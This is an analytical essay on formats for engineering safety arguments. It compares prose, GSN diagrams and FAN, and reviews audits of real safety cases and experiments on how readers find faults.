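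His method would need some changes for safety arguments. In a proof, "by steps 2 and 3" is a complete reason because those steps guarantee the next one. Safety arguments are rarely deductive, so the writer also has to explain how likely the conclusion is and what could overturn it. For example, numbering would show that the claim about the relief valve depends on the bench tests, but not that those tests were run in clean air and so poorly predict how the valve will perform on the coast.

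### Text with rules

Heavner and Holloway propose two formats that are stricter than prose but contain no diagrams. One, which they call a monograph, has four sections. The first gives the main conclusion and any assumptions that apply to the whole argument. The second is an indented list of all the supporting conclusions, from the top down. The third argues for each of them from the bottom up, so that readers never have to accept a premise before seeing the support for it. The fourth is a glossary. The writer can follow templates, such as "By applying [warrant] to the [evidence], we conclude [conclusion]", where "warrant" is used roughly in Toulmin's sense.

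The other format replaces the third section with a table that has columns for a label, a conclusion and the argument for it. Heavner and Holloway suggest the monograph for readers who are new to a field, and the table for experts, who may think harder if they have to fill in some steps. They base this on studies of how people learn from texts, which may not apply to reviewers looking for errors. They also advise writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is.

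Their own example, the control system argument again, shows that these formats still leave room for slips. One entry in its list of premises, "Probability of Hazard H2 occurring", isn't a claim. In the table, the assumption is that analysts have found all hazards, but in the monograph it is only that they have found all *software* hazards.

FAN has a rule against the first of these errors. Holloway requires every conclusion, premise and objection to be a statement that can be true or false, so "the test results report" is not allowed as a premise. The writer introduces definitions with the word "with", and a defined term must keep the same meaning throughout the document. This guards against the kind of shift in meaning that SCSC describes for the word "software". The writer must also use "is required by" if the premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, and "is justified by" if they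 are not.

One of Holloway's examples supports the claim that analysts have identified the hazards, which was an assumption in the control system argument. The premises are that the right people carried out a hazard assessment of an aircraft using the standard method, that their assumptions about the aircraft and its crew are accurate, and that regulators have endorsed the process. A reader can dispute each premise. An exercise in the same paper uses "unless" to state an exception. Three groups of four people make twelve people in total, unless the same four people are in every group. Safety engineers face the same problem when several pieces of evidence share one source.

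The reassuring argument on the Columbia slide could be written in FAN like this:

- **Believing** Crater overestimates the damage from the foam that hit Columbia
- **is justified by these premises**
  - Crater overestimated the damage in tests with foam.
  - The foam in the tests was similar enough to the foam that hit Columbia.
- **unless** Crater is unreliable for much larger pieces of foam.

The second premise is false, and writing it down makes that easy to see. But FAN's rules would also have allowed the argument without the second premise or the "unless" clause. The 2020 version required writers to explain their reasoning at every step, but Holloway dropped this requirement in 2023. Even when a writer includes an explanation, the rules can't ensure it is informative. In one of Holloway's valid examples, the stated reasoning is "non-deductive reasoning". People have to check the meaning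 of a FAN argument themselves, and Holloway has no plans to automate this.

### Diagrams or explicit structure?

The requirements that text formats place on the writer do not set them apart as a group from GSN, which suggests that the dispute is not mainly about diagrams.

| Format | Must claims be full statements? | Must each step have a stated reason? | Is there a set place for objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
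| Free prose | No | No | No |
| GSN, core rules | Yes | No, strategies are optional | No, only in an extension |
| Heavner and Holloway's formats | Yes, in principle | No, warrants are optional | No |
| Lamport's structured proofs | Yes | Yes | No |
| FAN, 2023 version | Yes | No | Yes, but its use is optional |

GSN is closer to FAN than FAN is to free prose, and the format that demands the most reasons is textual. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a writer should have to make an argument's structure explicit by stating each claim and showing what supports it. Holloway and Kelly largely agree about this. Kelly accepted that a short textual argument can be clear, and Holloway predicted the success of a text-based notation, not of free prose.

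A smaller dispute remains over diagrams, which show the overall shape of an argument at a glance. Numbered text lets an engineer trace the effects of a change just as arrows do, though with more turning of pages. Holloway points out that engineers can write FAN in any text editor and track changes with the tools that programmers already use. Which layout is easier to read may depend on the reader, and Holloway gives no figures on how many engineers share his dislike of diagrams.

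People who start with either prose or notation tend to end up using both. The Westland team added prose to its GSN diagrams, and Lamport recommends prose sketches alongside his numbered steps. The structure helps a reviewer find each step, but the reviewer usually needs the prose to judge it.

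## What errors were found when real safety cases were audited?

Holloway's high opinion of the Opalinus Clay safety case came from an audit that he published with three researchers at the University of Virginia. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports the fallacies, or faulty steps of reasoning, found in three industrial safety cases. The team wanted to know how common fallacies are and what kinds occur. They read one case in prose and two in GSN, but the audit is a poor test of which format is better.

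The team collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two team members read each case independently, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list. They did not assess whether the systems were safe.

| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final total |
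|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced aircraft separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole-airspace control | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay waste store | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Opalinus Clay total is lower than reviewer A's count because the reviewers later agreed that one of the three findings was not a fallacy.

### The faults in each case

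The first safety case came from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. EUROCONTROL wanted to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that the same airspace could hold more traffic. The most common fault, accounting for 16 of the 29 instances, was "using the wrong reasons", which means supporting a claim with irrelevant premises. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that various aspects of the training had been specified. A course can be specified in detail and still teach pilots the wrong things, so only the fourth premise was relevant.

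However, 15 of these 16 instances repeated a single inference. If they count as one fault, the total for the nine pages falls from 29 to 15. The other 14 faults were four ambiguous uses of language, four generalisations from too little evidence, three wrong conclusions, one piece of irrelevant material (a "red herring"), one omission of key evidence and one more case of the wrong reasons.

The second safety case was a preliminary study of whether a single case could cover all of EUROCONTROL's airspace. Its two pages of GSN contained two arguments that "the airspace is safe", one covering each geographical area in turn and the other based on the rules for the whole airspace. The reviewers found six ambiguous uses of language, four red herrings, two omissions of key evidence and two fallacies of composition (assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole). Neither argument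 covered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. Every region could follow the rules internally while the system as a whole broke them. The parts-to-whole patterns from Adelard and from Kelly and McDermid guard against this mistake, but the core rules of GSN do not.

The Opalinus Clay case argues that the clay is stable enough for a radioactive waste store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with it, but Reviewer A found two omissions of key evidence. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the case did not mention any rejected scenarios or the reasons for rejecting them. The case also described its treatment of uncertainty as pessimistic or conservative without giving evidence. Both reviewers considered the case the most compelling of the three arguments.

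### How far the reviewers agreed

The two reviewers independently agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies on the final list. In the aircraft separation case, all four shared findings were instances of the repeated inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. They agreed on none of the case's 14 other faults. Each found two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic.

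The reviewers' findings overlapped so little that both probably missed some faults. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found four of the ten faults that A found. If B also found 40% of all the faults in that case, B's eight findings imply a total of about 20, including six that neither reviewer found. This is only a rough estimate, because some faults are easier to spot than others. In the Opalinus Clay case, B missed both of the faults on the final list, so the 22 pages may have contained more than two.

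### Was the prose better, or were its faults harder to see?

The results fit two opposite explanations. The Opalinus Clay case may have been a better argument, partly because it was written in prose, as Holloway might expect. Or all three arguments may have been equally flawed, and GSN made the flaws easier to find, as Kelly might expect.

The flight training example somewhat supports the second explanation. GSN places the premises directly beneath the claim, so a reader can compare each one with it. In a paragraph, three sentences about training specifications might have seemed like adequate support, but nobody tested this by rewriting the argument as prose.

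A separate review of the Opalinus Clay case gives more support to the first explanation. At the request of the Swiss government, nine specialists spent about seven months examining it. They sent two rounds of written questions to Nagra, the organisation responsible for planning the disposal of Switzerland's radioactive waste, and met its staff twice. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety of Disposal of Spent Fuel, HLW and Long-lived ILW in Switzerland* (2004) reports that the specialists were impressed by the strength and quality of the safety case, and that they thought the chapter drawing the main arguments together was clear and well argued.

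The specialists did find faults of the sort that Kelly attributes to prose. Some assertions had no support and no reference to a document that might contain it. Nagra spread its discussion of single issues across several chapters, so readers constantly had to cross-check. The report's use of the words "scenarios", "conceptualisations" and "cases" also confused the specialists. Two of their other criticisms resemble reviewer A's. They wanted clearer criteria for choosing the extreme "what if?" cases, and they noted that Nagra had not shown that one of its statistical assumptions was conservative.

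The specialists read far more than the two auditors did, so these findings do not show how much the auditors missed. The *Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report* by Johnson, Schneider and colleagues (2002) runs to more than 290 pages, so the auditors' 22 pages must have been an extract or a shorter version. The specialists also read many of the supporting documents. Still, the specialists' praise makes it unlikely that the prose was merely hiding a bad argument.

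Even if the argument was better, the prose may not be the reason, because the systems were very different. In every case that Johnson and colleagues analysed, the highest radiation dose was below the Swiss limit, often by several orders of magnitude. It is easier to argue convincingly with that margin than to argue for flying aircraft closer together. The safety cases also differed in maturity. All three came before the system was in operation, but the whole-airspace document only assessed whether a safety case was possible, while the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency called Nagra's documents remarkably mature for their stage.

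The auditors also read the diagrams without their accompanying text. The aircraft separation case was a prose document with a GSN version in an appendix, and the auditors read only the appendix to keep the work manageable. The whole-airspace report was also mostly prose. The main text may have contained some of the "missing" evidence, as well as definitions that would have resolved the ambiguities. Engineers who use GSN often supply such text, as the Westland team did after each fragment of its diagram.

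Nobody assigned formats to teams at random, either, so the teams that used GSN may have differed in skill or resources from the one that wrote prose. There were only two reviewers, both co-authors of the paper. The paper doesn't name them, but Holloway, who prefers text, may have been one.

Someone who knew air traffic control might also have judged the first case differently. In his slides for *Safety Assessment Training Workshop*, the safety consultant Fowler (2008) called the aircraft separation case "still one of the best examples" of an air traffic safety case. Specialists may have been able to fill in the missing steps that the auditors counted as faults, or they may have overlooked the faults because they already believed the conclusion.

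The audit therefore supports only modest conclusions about format. Writers using GSN still cited irrelevant evidence and ignored interactions between regions. A prose argument could satisfy two critical readers, and a longer version could satisfy nine specialists. The difference between 43 faults and two can't be used to estimate how much either format helps.

### Could a computer have found the faults?

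Graydon used the audit's results to examine the idea of writing safety arguments in symbolic logic and letting software check them. There would be a good case for doing this if checking an argument's form were enough to find its errors.

A formal fallacy is visible in the pattern of an argument, whatever its words mean. One example is "If the valve is faulty, the alarm sounds; the alarm sounded; so the valve is faulty." The alarm may have had another cause, and the same pattern is invalid for any subject. An informal fallacy is visible only to someone who understands what the argument says. Graydon went through the types of fallacy in the audit and found that none of the 45 instances was strictly formal:

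| Type | Number | Why a proof checker could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | 16 | The writer can enter a rule that links the evidence to the claim |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | Someone has to define each symbol in ordinary words |
| Omitted evidence | 5 | The software has no information about what evidence is needed |
| Red herring | 5 | A rule can make an irrelevant premise look relevant |
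| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The writer can enter the generalisation as a rule |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | The writer can enter a rule that leads to it |
| Composition | 2 | The software has no information about how the parts interact |

For example, an engineer could enter the rule "if the team has reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed, then the software meets its deadlines". A proof checker would correctly derive the conclusion from those two premises. But a person has to notice that code review and unit tests may show nothing about how fast the program runs in service.

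Ambiguity can defeat a proof checker even when every premise is true in some sense. Graydon demonstrates this with a short program in Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from facts and rules. The program contains three statements:

1. Desert Bank is a bank.
2. A bank is next to a river.
3. If X is a kind of Z, and Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y.

Prolog substitutes Desert Bank for X, "bank" for Z and "river" for Y, and concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The derivation follows the rules, but Desert Bank is a financial institution and "bank" in the second statement means the edge of a river. Prolog treats the two meanings as one because both statements use the same symbol. A proof checker could miss the shifting meaning of "software" in SCSC's example for the same reason.

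Whether a lack of evidence supports a conclusion depends on how thorough the search was and whether it could have found what it was looking for. A householder who has opened the garage and seen no car can reasonably conclude that there is no car inside. Greenwell and colleagues give a similar-looking argument as an example of a fallacy: analysts have identified all the credible hazards, because there is no evidence of any others. That argument doesn't mention any search for other hazards. The reviewers disagreed at first about an argument of this type in the Opalinus Clay case, and this was the finding they withdrew.

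Graydon also searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety or security arguments, and selected 20 papers. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in an argument's conclusion. None of the 20 gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one tried to show there was a problem to solve. It cited the audit as evidence that logical fallacies are common and proposed to catch them with software, but software would probably miss the kind of fallacies the audit found.

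Formalisation can also introduce mistakes. Two of the papers included a formal rule that prevented one GSN goal from supporting another, although GSN explicitly allows this. A program that correctly enforced the rule could reject sound diagrams.

The survey is limited because Graydon selected and assessed the papers alone, and the lack of evidence for a benefit does not show that there is none. Nobody knew how often reviewers miss formal fallacies, and Graydon proposed experiments to find out. The audit covered only three arguments, too few to show that formal fallacies are rare elsewhere.

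Most of this criticism applies to symbolic logic more than to GSN. Eleven of the 20 papers proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbols. Four others proposed formalising the syntax of diagrams, and Graydon found no evidence in them that writers often make the errors this would prevent. People who recommend GSN usually expect a human to read the words in the boxes. A diagram could help that reader notice an irrelevant premise that software couldn't detect.

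Software might also help by prompting writers for missing premises. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, point out that programs can check the connections in a GSN diagram but can't interpret the text in each shape. They propose replacing the text with a fixed vocabulary, which they drew from the whole-airspace case. A program could then flag the pattern "part 1 is safe and part 2 is safe, so the system is safe" unless the writer had included a statement about interactions.

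Yuan and colleagues had not yet tested their method on the faults that the auditors found. It would probably catch the composition fallacy in the whole-airspace case if the writers had used the right vocabulary. The writers could then pass the program's check by adding "the regions do not interact", which is false because controllers hand aircraft from one region to the next. The check would still be useful, since a reviewer is more likely to challenge a false assumption if it is written down.

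### What doubts do people raise about real cases?

Safety arguments can also fail without containing a fallacy. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters, the reasons for doubt that FAN introduces with "unless". The team searched two decades of literature for safety arguments with published defeaters and added arguments of their own for small drones, which gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled the defeaters, and the team sorted them into seven categories.

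Only one category is logical fallacies, for which the team used the names from the 2006 work. The other six mostly concern the system, its surroundings or the evidence:

- **Context:** the pilot miscalculates how long the flight will take, or the wind drains the battery faster than expected.
- **Evidence:** the tests that set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence, or the training data for a machine learning model left out the wind patterns around tall buildings.
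- **Requirements:** nobody required the drone's diagnostics to check its communications system.
- **System structure:** an electrical short damages the transmitter, and there is no backup.
- **Deliberate attack:** someone jams the communications.
- **Uncertainty:** random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle, or something unforeseen makes it misidentify one.

A drone's safety case might claim that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and support this with a reading from the battery monitor. The inference fails if nobody has calibrated the monitor, but in any format it looks sound to a reader who doesn't know enough about battery monitors to think of that. A format with a set place for objections can prompt the reader to look for one, but it doesn't show which one to look for.

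Gohar and colleagues do not report how many defeaters fell into each category, so we can't tell from the taxonomy how common each kind of doubt is. Their sample was small, several of the categories overlap, and they have yet to test with users whether the taxonomy helps people find defeaters. The taxonomy does show that people who question real safety cases raise many doubts that a check of the reasoning alone would miss.

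### Which errors can explicit structure reveal?

The audit and the two taxonomies suggest a rough division of errors by how much a reader needs to know to find them.

| Type of error | What explicit structure can show | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim, circular support or unused premise | The error itself, often by software | How to repair it |
| Irrelevant evidence or wrong conclusion | The claim next to its support | Whether the support bears on the claim |
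| Ambiguous term | Where the term appears, and its definition if the rules require one | Whether the meaning stays the same |
| Inference from parts to a whole | A missing premise about interactions, if a pattern or program asks for it | Whether the parts interact |
| Too little evidence | Which evidence the writer relied on | How much evidence is enough |
| False premise, missing hazard or omitted counter-evidence | Only what someone has written down | What is true of the real system |

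Explicit structure can fully reveal only the errors in the first row, and even there a writer can disguise circular support by rewording the claim. None of the 45 fallacies in the audit belongs in that row. Thirty-six belong in the next three rows, where structure can show a careful reader where to look. In the flight training example, that reader needs to understand the difference between "specified" and "valid", but not how to train a pilot. The remaining nine are hasty generalisations and omissions of key evidence, which are hard to judge without knowing the subject.

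These proportions would probably look different if the auditors had been experts in air traffic control or nuclear waste. They chose cases that non-experts could follow, so they were likely to find faults in reasoning and miss faults of fact. The specialists who reviewed the Opalinus Clay case could find both. Nagra had argued that after about a million years, the waste would be about as hazardous as a rich deposit of uranium ore of similar volume. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency team accepted this as a reason to limit how far into the future the calculations went, but warned against relying on such comparisons elsewhere. The radioactive substances that contributed most of the calculated dose, such as iodine-129, are not present in uranium ore. A reader who did not know this could have checked every inference without seeing the problem.

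## What do experiments on readers show?

The audit could not show whether faults are easier to find in prose or in GSN, because its three safety cases differed in much more than format. A controlled experiment could, by giving randomly chosen groups of readers the same safety argument in different formats and counting the faults each group finds. Holloway knew of no adequate experiment in 2008, and eighteen years later nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same argument in prose and in GSN or CAE.

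Some notation designers acknowledge that evidence is missing. In *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM*, Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli present a diagram language for a newer assurance case standard. They repeat Kelly's complaint that free text can be unclear and badly structured, but add that the new standard's benefits still need empirical evaluation.

Opinions are easier to find than experiments. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports the views of 19 practitioners, of whom 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used narrative reports. Many thought that notation helped them and their colleagues organise information. Four criticised it, and one complained that extras such as context and packages distract from the premises and the reasoning. These opinions are weak evidence about whether notation helps readers find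 faults, because people may enjoy working with a notation and still miss as many faults as before.

The nearest experiments used other kinds of document, mainly risk assessments, safety standards, descriptions of business processes and very short arguments.

### Looking up facts

Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, gave 61 professionals a security risk assessment of an online banking service. Each person was randomly given a table based on an American government template, a diagram in CORAS (a language that uses icons for elements such as threats and vulnerabilities), or the same diagram with labelled boxes instead of icons. Participants had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which vulnerabilities could lead to an unauthorised transaction through the bank's app.

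The team measured precision (the share of a reader's answers that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the reader gave).

| Version | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 92% | 92% |
| Diagram with text labels | 83% | 77% |
| Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% |

The table outperformed the icon diagram on both measures and the labelled diagram on recall, all by statistically significant margins. Its advantage extended to harder questions, which required readers to combine several facts and pick out the lowest or highest value. Scores on these questions were only slightly lower in all three groups.

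However, a mistake in the online survey put names from the table version into five of the diagram groups' questions. Labunets and colleagues discarded those five questions for everyone, but the confusion may still have slowed the diagram readers or made them less confident on the other seven. Many volunteers also dropped out before finishing.

Even without these problems, the experiment would provide little evidence about prose, because a table of this kind is itself a structured notation. The result is evidence against assuming that diagrams are the best structured notation. The experiment also tested only the ability to find information, since every question had an answer in the document and nobody had to judge whether the risk assessment was right.

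*An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) compared text labels with graphical markings for showing risks on the same kind of diagram. Readers understood both equally well, but those with the graphical markings spent 23% less time on each task.

Two small experiments by another team come closer to safety engineering and do include text. *Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2016) reports the pilot, in which computer science undergraduates had to find ten requirements in either a two-page extract from a safety standard for aircraft or railway software, or diagrams of the same extract. The team discarded the results of six students whose answers looked careless, which left eight students with diagrams and seven with text. On a measure that combines precision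 and recall, the diagram group scored 0.58 and the text group 0.57. The diagram group was slower, and its score per minute was 24% lower.

Most of the diagram readers had failed the same question, about when a requirement applies. The standards give this information in a compact table, while the diagram spread it over at least 14 boxes. Without that question, the diagram group did 15% better than the text group. The team calculated this after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence for diagrams, but it fits the finding by Labunets and colleagues that tables are good for looking things up.

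In the follow-up, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models* (de la Vara, Marín and colleagues, 2017), 16 students each used diagrams for one standard and text for the other, so nobody read the same material twice. Average scores were 17% higher with diagrams, but a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.096). With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a useful benefit. Seven of the 16 disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand.

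### Readers with and without training

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues, 2012), had 196 participants. It compared flowcharts with "written use cases", which describe a process in numbered steps and list the exceptions underneath. Such use cases are closer to structured prose than to free prose. Students in Eindhoven and Berlin, who had studied process modelling, stood in for business analysts, while students in Sydney, who had no such training, stood in for ordinary business users.

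Every student answered the same six multiple-choice questions three times. They first answered after reading only irrelevant background about the company, so that the researchers could subtract what they already knew or could guess. They answered again after reading the process in one format, and a third time after reading it in the other. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Students | Format they read first | Before reading | After the first format | After both |
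|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven (trained) | Flowchart | 1.96 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Eindhoven (trained) | Text | 1.78 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Berlin (trained) | Flowchart | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| Berlin (trained) | Text | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| Sydney (untrained) | Flowchart | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Sydney (untrained) | Text | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |

Trained students learned from both formats, perhaps slightly more from the flowchart (p = 0.054). Untrained students learned from the text, but their gain from the flowchart was too small to distinguish from chance. A direct comparison of the untrained students' gains from text and flowchart was also inconclusive, with only about 20 students in each group, so these results don't prove that text is better for untrained readers.

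Ottensooser and colleagues recommend giving readers the text first and then the flowchart, because students who read them in this order kept improving. The evidence is strongest for the untrained students, among whom those who started with the text ended a full point higher than those who started with the flowchart. In Eindhoven, the final scores were almost the same whichever came first. The experiment also had no group that read the text twice, so part of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the material.

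The results do support Holloway's view that people differ in what they can read easily. Among students who started with the text, those who read a lot of fiction gained more than the others, but among students who started with the flowchart, the fiction readers gained less. Students who often worked with flowcharts also learned more from them, but feeling comfortable with flowcharts made no difference.

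A safety case has readers who are trained in GSN and readers who are not. An assessor may have used it for years, while the manager who has to accept the risk may never have seen it. The Westland reviewer who thought that a goal's position on the page showed its importance made an untrained reader's mistake.

### Finding what the document leaves out

Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, tested how well each format helped non-experts identify safety hazards. Identifying hazards is closer to the hardest part of reviewing a safety argument than extracting information from a document is, because the reader has to think of something the writer may have missed.

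Labunets and colleagues summarise this experiment and two earlier ones from the same series. Text was more effective for finding threats that involve the system's functions and the behaviour of its users, and diagrams were more effective for threats that come from its internal workings. This seems plausible, since someone who reads "the driver acknowledges the warning" may ask what happens if the driver does not, while someone looking at a diagram of components may ask about the connections between them. So the better format may depend on the kind of hazard that is missing. But the documents described how a system works and did not argue that it was safe, and a reader who has just been told that all hazards are under control may look less hard for another.

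### Judging how strong an argument is

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) did use arguments, though only two to four statements at a time. In one example, a transport company's website shows that a train will be on time, its app shows that the train will be 20 minutes late, and a third statement is that hackers have corrupted the company's database. A fourth statement, about the company's share price, is irrelevant.

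The researchers gave 41 master's students such statements as text only. Another 57 students received the same text with a graph, in which an arrow from one statement to another meant that the first attacked, or counted against, the second. Everyone rated the strength of each statement from 1 to 4. The researchers checked whether the ratings obeyed rules from the mathematical theory of argumentation. One rule is that two sets of statements with the same pattern of attacks should get the same ratings, whatever the statements are about.

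The graph group followed the rules more often. For one pair of tasks with the same pattern, 65% of the graph group gave matching ratings, compared with 7% of the text group. On some easier comparisons, almost everyone in both groups succeeded.

This is the strongest experimental result in favour of showing an argument's structure, but it does not show that the graph group judged the arguments better. The graph showed them which statements attacked which, while the text group had to work this out. More seriously, the rule rewards people for ignoring the content. A safety reviewer should not treat two arguments alike because they have the same structure. A test with 3,000 successes and one weak objection deserves a different rating from a test with three successes and one devastating objection. A reader can find the faults in the Greenwell audit, all of them, only by thinking about what the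 words mean.

Fewer experiments have tested longer arguments. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave psychology students an argument to read either as text or as an argument map, a diagram of claims with the reasons for and against them. Students who read the map remembered more of the argument but showed no clear advantage in understanding it. Better memory might help a reviewer notice that page 40 contradicts page 3, but it could also help them remember a bad argument.

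### Reading a map and making one

All of these experiments gave people a finished document. Drawing an argument map could have quite different benefits, because the person drawing it has to decide what the claims are and what supports each of them.

Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied university students who spent much of a seminar drawing maps of arguments from philosophical texts. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test improved much more than a comparison group's. The students were not assigned to the seminar at random, and they also got a lot of practice and feedback, so the maps may not explain all of the improvement. The test questions were in ordinary prose, so if the maps helped, they made students better at reading arguments without maps. That would be a good reason to train reviewers by having them draw arguments, but it would not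 show that companies should publish their safety cases as diagrams.

Labunets and colleagues make a similar distinction for risk assessments, which a few experts write and many other people read. They report that diagrams did better in short experiments on producing a risk assessment, but that in studies lasting several days the results were mixed or the two methods performed equally well. The advantage seen in short experiments may therefore disappear in a real project.

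One experiment on safety arguments, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), studied writers and tested whether the choice of notation affects the structure of the argument. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), a later company paper, cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN encourages this bias, because the writer sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

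The later paper also describes safety cases at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases for the system, each with a GSN version for the auditors and a probabilistic version for its own engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version, the company kept GSN but asked engineers to record every reason to doubt the argument, and tried to eliminate each doubt. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed.

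For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted new code for review. When asked whether they did so, they had always answered yes. When Hobbs and his colleagues asked whether anyone could think of an exception, some programmers replied that people did not always publish new results when they resubmitted code they had changed after a review, which had worried these programmers for some time.

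This was not a controlled experiment. The company was examining the same product for the seventh time, and people who look for problems usually find some. But the company used GSN both before and after the change, so using GSN can't explain why the problems were found. The new question is a better explanation, and a company could ask it in any format.

### An experiment that would answer the question

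Researchers have mostly tested whether people can find or remember what a document contains. The main gap is that they have rarely planted a flaw in a long argument and counted how many qualified reviewers caught it. Many of the readers were students, and most of the documents were short enough to read in a few minutes.

A better experiment would start with at least two real safety arguments of about 30 pages each, from different industries. Experts would repair them as well as they could, and the researchers would then write each one in four formats:

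1. Free prose by a good technical writer.
2. Structured prose.
3. A GSN diagram.
4. A GSN diagram with a prose commentary.

If reviewers did better with the second format than the first, the likely reason would be its explicit structure. A difference in performance between the second and third would show what the diagram adds. The fourth is close to what the Westland team produced. Every version would have to contain the same information. A good test of this, used by Ottensooser and colleagues, is whether a person could reconstruct each version from the other.

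The researchers would then plant the same faults in all four versions. One claim might have no support, and another might rest on irrelevant evidence. A word might change meaning between sections. The argument might treat a system as safe because its parts are safe, or rely on tests in clean air for a valve that will be used in salt air. At least one serious hazard should be missing. Explicit structure ought to help readers most with the unsupported claim and least with the missing hazard. If GSN readers found more of every kind of fault, the notation would be more useful than we would expect from its rules.

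Some reviewers should get a version without planted faults, because otherwise a format that makes people suspicious of everything would appear to work very well. Holloway asked whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. In safety the second is usually worse, but rejecting sound arguments also has drawbacks, so researchers should report the two error rates separately.

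The main readers should be working safety assessors with training in all the formats. Such people exist, since 11 of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* had used both notation and narrative. Testing a separate group of managers and engineers without GSN training would show how much the benefits depend on the reader. Each person could review one argument in one format and a different argument in another, as in the second experiment by de la Vara and colleagues.

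By a rough calculation, this would take about 36 reviews per format. In the audit's whole-airspace case, one reviewer found 40% of the faults that the other had found. Suppose that prose reviewers find the same share of the planted faults, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55%. Each format then needs about 170 opportunities to find a fault, which is 21 reviews of an argument with eight faults if every find is independent. But some reviewers are better than others, and a correlation of only 0.1 between one person's finds raises the number to about 36. That is a lot of assessors to hire for a day or two, though Labunets and colleagues recruited 61 professionals for a much shorter task at 20 euros each.

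The most important result would be the share of serious faults that reviewers find in a fixed time. The researchers should also record false alarms, whether each reviewer would accept the system, and how confident they are. Graydon suggests measuring agreement between assessors when nobody knows the right answer, because some of them must be wrong if their answers differ widely. The people who score the reviews should not know which format each reviewer read.

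Because this design would give every version the same content, it could not test one of the main benefits Kelly expected from notation, which is that it makes writers state steps they would otherwise leave out. Testing that would require a second experiment, on writers. The researchers would give teams the same file of evidence, with a known gap in it, and randomly assign each team a format. Independent assessors would then check whether each finished argument mentions the gap. One group should write in plain prose but also follow the QNX instruction to record every doubt, since that instruction may help more than any notation.

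## Can notation make a weak argument look rigorous?

The GSN safety cases at BlackBerry QNX satisfied the auditors but missed problems, and a prose safety case can do the same. Critics of notation also claim that a diagram can give people more confidence in an argument than the same reasoning would in plain sentences.

### How a diagram could mislead

Nothing in a diagram shows that a hazard is missing. Suppose a system has four serious hazards and the analysts found three. The writer draws three branches, each ending in evidence, and the tree looks the same as it would if there were only three hazards. A reader who has learned to look for unsupported goals will find none, and may conclude that the argument is complete.

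The shapes can also make uncertain things look settled. A circle marked "Fire analysis" looks the same whether the analysis took a year or an afternoon, and the arrow above it doesn't show whether the analysis nearly proves the claim or barely bears on it. In the experiment by Vesic and colleagues, people who saw a graph were more likely to give similar ratings to arguments with the same layout. If safety reviewers do this too, a weak argument could seem more credible because it has the same layout as a strong one.

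Descriptions of the notation may add to the effect. In the safety case for the RAF's Tornado jet, *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) states that GSN "enables clear communication of complex, comprehensive and defensible argument". This praises the notation rather than the Tornado argument, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

Drawing diagrams also takes time. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* (2021) that a safety case costs money, which probably comes out of some other safety activity. In the worst case they consider, the work does nothing for safety but still seems valuable to engineers. An engineer who spends a week rearranging boxes in a diagram may feel that this has made the system safer.

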